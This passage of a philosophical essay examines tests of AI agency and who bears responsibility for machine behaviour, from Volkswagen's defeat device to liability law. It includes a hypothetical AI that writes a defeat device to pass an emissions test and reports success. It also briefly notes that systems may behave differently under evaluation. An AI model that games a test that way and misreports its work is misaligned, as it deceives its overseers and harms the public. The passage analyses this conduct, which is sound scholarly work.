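The question being asked can give good reason to choose one frame over another, so Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but someone who wants to know whether a car will hit a wall has good reason to measure its speed relative to the wall. A manager who wants to know whether the robot will cope with a new floor tonight should draw the boundary around the frozen robot, but one who wants to know whether it will cope by next month should include retraining. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive usefulness as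 one possible principle. They also say their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no precise definition of a frame and no formal proof.

The robot's behaviour does not depend on the frame. All observers can agree that it will keep going north until someone retrains it, even if they disagree about whether to call it an agent.

### Degrees of agency

Some tests give degrees instead of a yes or no. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

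- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

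On this account, a search engine has less agency than a system that can find relevant papers and write a literature review by itself. The warehouse robot does fairly well on the first three characteristics. Its planning is weak if it treats each trip separately, and stronger if it learned to save its battery for the evening rush. Freezing the parameters changes none of this, because the characteristics concern what the developers specified and how the system acts, not whether it is still learning.

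Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because they work only inside a factory and affect only the intended product. This fits poorly with treating agency as a matter of degree. A welding arm acts directly on a car body, and being indoors doesn't seem to make its effect any less direct. Its low agency is easier to explain by underspecification, since engineers usually program each of its movements. The warehouse robot also never leaves the building, but nobody programmed its choice of aisle.

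Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile across four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) rather than a single score. The robot would have high autonomy and very low generality, while a language-model agent that needs approval for every action might have low autonomy and high generality.

The Functional Intentionality Test of Chiappetta and Mahari does produce a single score. Evaluators give a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C). Volition here means starting actions without a prompt, and temporal commitment means keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions. Coherence is how well the system's steps and explanations fit together as means to an end. The score is the plain average:

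(P + F + V + T + C) / 5.

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Level 1 starts at a score of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that their imaginary contract-drafting system scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3.

Suppose an evaluator gives the frozen robot 3 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 1 for volition, 2 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. The average is 2.0, which puts the robot at level 2. If a colleague gives it 2 for purpose and agrees on everything else, the average is 1.8 and the robot drops to level 1. A one-point disagreement can therefore change the recommended amount of oversight.

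Averaging also hides differences between systems. A system with no foresight and full marks on the other dimensions scores 3.2, as does one with 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. The first is probably more dangerous, because it pursues its purpose persistently without anticipating any consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari partly allow for this by recommending limits on particular dimensions, such as restricting long tasks when foresight is low.

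They say that nobody has validated the test. The thresholds are provisional, no studies have examined whether evaluators agree, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Validation would have to show that the scores predict something, such as how often a system does harm that its users don't notice. Until then, the five dimensions are more useful as a checklist than their average is as a measurement.

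### Three systems compared

The table shows how the tests apply to an ordinary thermostat, the frozen warehouse robot, and a language-model agent with frozen parameters that plans deliveries and can read messages and keep notes. The grades in the last two rows are rough estimates.

| Test | Thermostat | Warehouse robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | No, its rules never change | Perhaps at the staff's level; no at the developers' level | Yes if its notes count as rules; no if only its parameters do |
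| Johnson and Noorman: causal efficacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johnson and Noorman: acting for | Yes, as a metaphor | Yes, as a metaphor | Yes, as a metaphor |
| Johnson and Noorman: moral autonomy | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No alone; yes with its designers | No alone; yes with its training process | Yes where it adapts to news of a change |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Intends warmth only on the loose reading | Intends delivery only on the loose reading | Often has intentions, but hard to test |
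| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Chan and colleagues | Very low | Moderate | High if it can act without approval |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Probably level 0 | Level 1 or 2 | Probably level 2 or 3 |

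## Who is responsible for behaviour that nobody specified?

The warehouse robot that broke glassware by driving too fast had learned from a reward that counted only bins delivered on time. Nobody told it to break glasses, but somebody has to pay for them, and deciding whether the robot is an agent would not settle who. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that people and artefacts together make up the agency behind an outcome, but only people are responsible for it. They apply this view to a fraud that engineers wrote into a car's software, and then to an imaginary version in which no human wrote the cheating code.

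### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that American law classes as a defeat device. The software detected emissions tests and adjusted the catalytic converters and valves during them to reduce emissions. In normal driving it turned this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

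In the triad, Volkswagen's top managers were the users, because they wanted a car that met both the EPA's standards and their own performance targets, and they delegated the task. The engineers were the designers, and the defeat device was the artefact. "User" here means whoever commissions an artefact, so the drivers of the cars have no place in the new triad. They would have been users in the sense of Johnson's 2006 paper, where the user was the person typing words into a search engine.

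Johnson and Verdicchio hold that the fraud needed all three. The device made the cheating possible and also affected what the engineers intended, since they could hardly have planned to cheat this way without it. But nobody proposed blaming the software. Top management said the engineers had acted alone after realising that the engines would never meet the standards without more investment. Even if that was true, the managers had set both targets and intentionally created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure. Johnson and Verdicchio think this could make the managers responsible for starting the events that led to the fraud, whether or not they meant to break the law.

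Like developers who write a reward function, the managers set a measure of success, left the means open and got a result that satisfied the measure. The difference is that the engineers knew what the test was for and that they were cheating.

### When an AI designs the cheat

Johnson and Verdicchio imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and gives it the goal of passing the EPA test without making the car more costly. The AI reports success. The EPA later finds that the AI has written a defeat device.

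Suppose the AI tries thousands of designs and gives each one 100 points for passing the test, minus 1 point for every 10 euros it adds to the cost of the car. A better filter costs 300 euros and scores 70. A defeat device costs 10 euros and scores 99, so the AI chooses it. If the AI also subtracted 50 points for breaking the limit on the road, the defeat device would score 49 and the AI would choose the filter. Whoever wrote the scoring rule never asked for a cheat, but could have prevented this one by including a road test.

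The AI now takes the designer's place in the triad. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that it has no intentions, so it can be neither malicious nor negligent. Only the managers in this triad have intentions, so the inquiry turns to what they were thinking when they delegated the task, and to a second triad in which they were again the users and human software engineers designed the AI. The managers may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Or the engineers may have ignored an instruction to keep the AI within the law, or never asked whether it would work on anything the law restricts.

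If one AI system had designed another, investigators would have to trace the history back until they reached a triad that included human users or designers. Johnson and Verdicchio apply this rule even to an imaginary superintelligence that sets its own goals, designs the solution and carries it out. Even then, people must at some point have delegated goals to machines, and they may have been negligent in failing to set adequate limits.

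There are people behind every machine, so the rule will always lead to someone, but sometimes nobody it leads to will be at fault. Suppose the AI that cheated was the fifth in a line of systems that each designed the next, and that the builders of the first had tested it carefully and prohibited illegal designs. Blaming them would be like blaming a woman for her great-grandson's crime. Johnson and Verdicchio admit that a long chain makes responsibility difficult, though not impossible, to attribute, but they don't say how to weigh a remote decision against a recent one.

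Their reason for restricting responsibility to people is that both moral and legal responsibility exist to motivate those who can prevent harm. This reason gives more guidance than the chain does. In the example, the managers who put the fifth system to work could have ordered a road test, but by then the builders of the first system could do nothing.

A critic might reply that penalties also change what a learning system does, as the 50 points did. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, discusses Hellström's suggestion that advanced learning makes it more reasonable to hold robots responsible, since they would respond to praise and blame. But somebody has to impose the penalty on the robot. A company that pays nothing for the harm its robot does has less reason to retrain it, so we would still need to motivate the company.

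A more serious difficulty is that unjust practices can also motivate people. If a court jailed a randomly chosen engineer after every accident, engineers would probably be more careful, but most people would still object that the jailed engineer had done nothing wrong. Blame therefore can't be justified by its usefulness alone, and the best-known argument that nobody is responsible for what some machines do is about justice.

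### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. You are responsible if you burn down your house while using it normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

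Matthias thinks that machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. He imagines a Mars vehicle that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross, steers by those records, and one day falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was acting on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. In a third, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

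Matthias argues that better programming would not remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. He also says that programmers gradually lose control as they move from written rules to neural networks, which they can only test. If such a network keeps learning in use, even the test results go out of date, and part of the control passes to the machine's surroundings. Matthias thinks that society will not give up such machines, so he concludes that there will be more and more harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

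Many current systems reach users with frozen parameters, so the part of his argument about learning in use does not apply to them directly, though the part about testing still does.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the control he expects people to have. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that a cautious setting misses 1 cancer and wrongly alarms 95 healthy people, while a stricter one misses 5 and wrongly alarms 19. Developers who choose the cautious setting cannot say which healthy people will get a false alarm, but they have accepted 76 more false alarms to catch 4 more cancers. Matthias says that the programmer did the best he could and cannot justly be held responsible if everyone knew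 the program's limits. That is a reason not to blame the programmer, but it is also the kind of explanation we expect from someone who is answerable for a decision.

Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it can't rule out a particular error. If 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, an executive may still get one of the others. But people often answer for risks that they know only as rates. An airline that skips inspections can't predict which of its planes will fail, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

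### Choosing a risk

Johnson's 2006 answer to the worm program was that people who release something they can't predict are taking a risk. Nyholm (2017) makes the same point with a simpler example in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. If you choose to use equipment that you know is dangerous, and a randomising program controls it, you are responsible for the harm it causes even though you could neither predict nor control that harm. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't create a responsibility gap.

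In her 2014 paper, Johnson argues that Matthias conflates a society's decision to use machines that nobody can understand or control with a decision to accept that nobody is responsible for them. A society could use such machines and still apply strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. Johnson also cites the view of Nagenborg and colleagues that engineers have a professional responsibility for dangerous products, including those they can't control.

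Strict liability can give the robot dog's maker a financial reason to prevent injuries, even when nobody can foresee a particular accident. Suppose a company sells 100,000 of the dogs, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of injuring a child in a given year. The company should expect about two injuries a year. If it has to pay 40,000 euros for each, the expected cost is 80,000 euros. A part that stops the dog from galloping costs 50 cents per dog, or 50,000 euros in all, so the company has a financial reason to fit it. Without liability, it would save money by leaving the part out. Liability here has the effect that Johnson and Verdicchio want responsibility to have.

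But paying for harm is different from deserving blame for it. Johnson is mainly concerned with accountability. Following Mark Bovens, she treats it as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. We can set up such a relationship for any machine. If the company tested its dogs thoroughly, fitted the part and warned parents, it could give a good account of itself after an accident, and there might be nobody to blame. Matthias is right about such cases, but they are not new. He says himself that nobody is responsible when a remotely controlled vehicle is lost on Mars through bad visibility and slow radio signals, and that society bears the cost.

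Johnson accepts that a responsibility gap could occur, but argues that it would result from what people chose to build and which excuses they chose to accept, rather than from the complexity of the technology. As in 2006, she worries that calling such an outcome inevitable distracts people from designing better machines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that nobody could justly be held responsible for the actions of autonomous weapons, and that using them would therefore be unethical. Johnson rejects his premise, but his conclusion supports her in one respect, since people can choose not to use such weapons.

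### Supervising a machine

Nyholm denies that machines such as self-driving cars act independently enough to create a responsibility gap. He grants that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent, because it pursues goals, represents its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But a person chose the destination, and someone can take over, stop the car or update its software. Nyholm therefore regards the car as a collaborator under human supervision.

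Nyholm's analogy is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult is ready to step in with orders. We would hold the adult responsible. He thinks a person who supervises a self-driving car, or an officer who sends out a military robot, is in the adult's position.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that present AI acts under supervision, but denies that people and machines are therefore acting together. He therefore also denies that we can use theories of shared action to work out who is responsible. The bank robbery suggests that he is right. If the adult had sent in a trained monkey or a remote-controlled drill, we would hold the adult responsible on the same grounds. In each case, the adult is responsible because they started the robbery and could have stopped it, whether or not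 they had a partner.

Supervision is also much easier to claim than to carry out. Nyholm compares two accidents from 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google said it clearly bore some responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, argue that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect passengers to stay alert enough to prevent them. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

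Offices have the same problem. A recruiter who must approve 960 automatic rejections in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether the score was fair. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. If responsibility should go to those who can prevent harm, it should go first to whoever set the recruiter's workload.

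Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best watch what it does, and who broadly understands how it works. These may be different people. For example, a passenger can stop a car, but the manufacturer may be the only one who sees how thousands of such cars behave on wet roads. Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps are therefore still justified, because the people involved often have no shared project. Nyholm also limits his view to machines that people can control or update, and accepts that real gaps might appear if people lost control of advanced robots.

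### People outside the triad

Johnson and Verdicchio chose users and designers for their triad because they regard these two groups as the most powerful people in such events. Fritz and colleagues describe a longer chain of people, and the example of the imaginary firm's résumé screener shows how many of them the triad omits.

| Person | Contribution | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | Wrote the résumés | Nothing useful |
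| Past hiring managers | Made the decisions that became the labels | Hired fairly |
| Whoever deleted the old files | Changed the hiring rates in the data | Kept a record of the deletion |
| Developers | Chose the data, features and loss | Compared scores for equally qualified men and women |
| The firm's managers | Commissioned the screener and relied on it | Required that comparison before using it |
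| Recruiters | Acted on the scores | Read some of the rejected résumés |

Only the developers and the firm's managers clearly belong to the triad. The past hiring managers may have influenced the scores more than either group, because the screener learned to predict their decisions. If they turned women away unfairly, they are to blame for that. But they had no reason to think they were also training a program, so it would be odd to blame them for what it did ten years later. How much someone helped cause a learned behaviour is therefore a poor measure of their responsibility for it. The triad rightly focuses on the developers and managers, who knew they were making a screener, but it can't explain where the pattern came from.

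Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning blame when several people are responsible the problem of many hands. A well-known example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and a poor response to the first reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person, because any one of the failures might not have been fatal without the others.

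Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If the developers and the firm's managers could each have discovered the screener's bias with an afternoon's work, each group is fully at fault for not doing that work, even though the other failed too. Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed total, so if a court awards 90,000 euros and the developers pay 60,000, the firm owes 30,000. The worry that blame gets smaller as it passes along a chain comes partly from treating it like money.

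Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose dealing with the problem in advance. Their "tracing" condition resembles Johnson and Verdicchio's search for a human triad, but they make it a requirement on how people design and run the whole system. At least one person must understand the system well enough, and be aware enough of their own moral position, to answer for what it does. If the firm can't name such a person for its screener, it has a reason not to switch the screener on.

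### Intention in law

Courts have to decide cases even if philosophers disagree about machine minds. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that they can, because legal intention has never depended only on what went on in someone's head. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind of its own.

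Gervais and Nay propose treating an AI system as an agent without legal personality, whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies. They would decide separately for each legal purpose whether to treat that conduct as intentional. Suppose a firm's AI agent offers a customer a discount that nobody at the firm foresaw. American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to form contracts without human review, and the firm's decision to deploy the agent supplies the intention that contract law requires. The same offer would be very weak evidence that anyone at the firm intended to deceive the customer, which a prosecutor might have to prove in a fraud case. A court could therefore attribute intention in the contract case but not in the fraud case without contradicting itself about what the machine is.

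Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin appear to take the opposite position in a 2024 article, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for other people. They also point out that the law can deal with such entities either by ascribing intentions to them or by holding actors to a standard of behaviour, usually that of a reasonable person. Under the second approach, a court hearing the imaginary Volkswagen case could ask whether a reasonable carmaker would have measured emissions on the road before selling the car, without having to establish what the AI intended.

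Gervais and Nay argue that it is a mistake to refuse to attribute intention to AI, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since both approaches hold people or companies responsible for what the machine does. It matters mainly where a legal rule requires intention and a standard of reasonableness cannot replace it, as in serious crimes and some contract disputes.

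### Three legal answers to "the AI did it"

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, adopted as Assembly Bill 316, directly addresses Matthias's argument. In a lawsuit over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes it as narrow.

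The rule is narrow because it removes an excuse without making anyone automatically liable. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer could argue, as Workday does, that employers make their own decisions. A developer could even argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system learned, which is most of Matthias's defence of the programmer. But the developer now has to support that claim with evidence about the particular harm, and can't rely on the fact that the system acted by itself. The words "developed, modified, or used" also cover more people than the triad does, since they include a company that retrains someone else's model.

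The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, goes further in one respect by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", which includes products sold on 9 December.

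The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, called a product defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. It listed the effect of any ability to keep learning after deployment among the circumstances to consider. The final directive keeps that factor, slightly reworded, and its recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. So the manufacturer would not be excused if the robot dog had taught itself to gallop after the parents bought it. The child's family would still have to show that the dog was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

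Courts can also treat a system's behaviour as part of its design. As Gervais and Nay explain, American courts traditionally regarded software as information or a service, so injured people usually had to identify a specific human error to prove negligence. That is hard with a chatbot, because nobody wrote the harmful reply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In July 2025 the court refused the company permission for an early appeal.

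The ruling allowed the mother to pursue these claims but did not decide whether they were true. It shifted the dispute from what the chatbot meant to choices that people at the company had made and could have made differently. Proving the claims may still be difficult. The mother would have to show that the design contributed to her son's death, and the experiments on training data showed that even developers often can't tell which of their choices produced a behaviour until they change one and train the model again.
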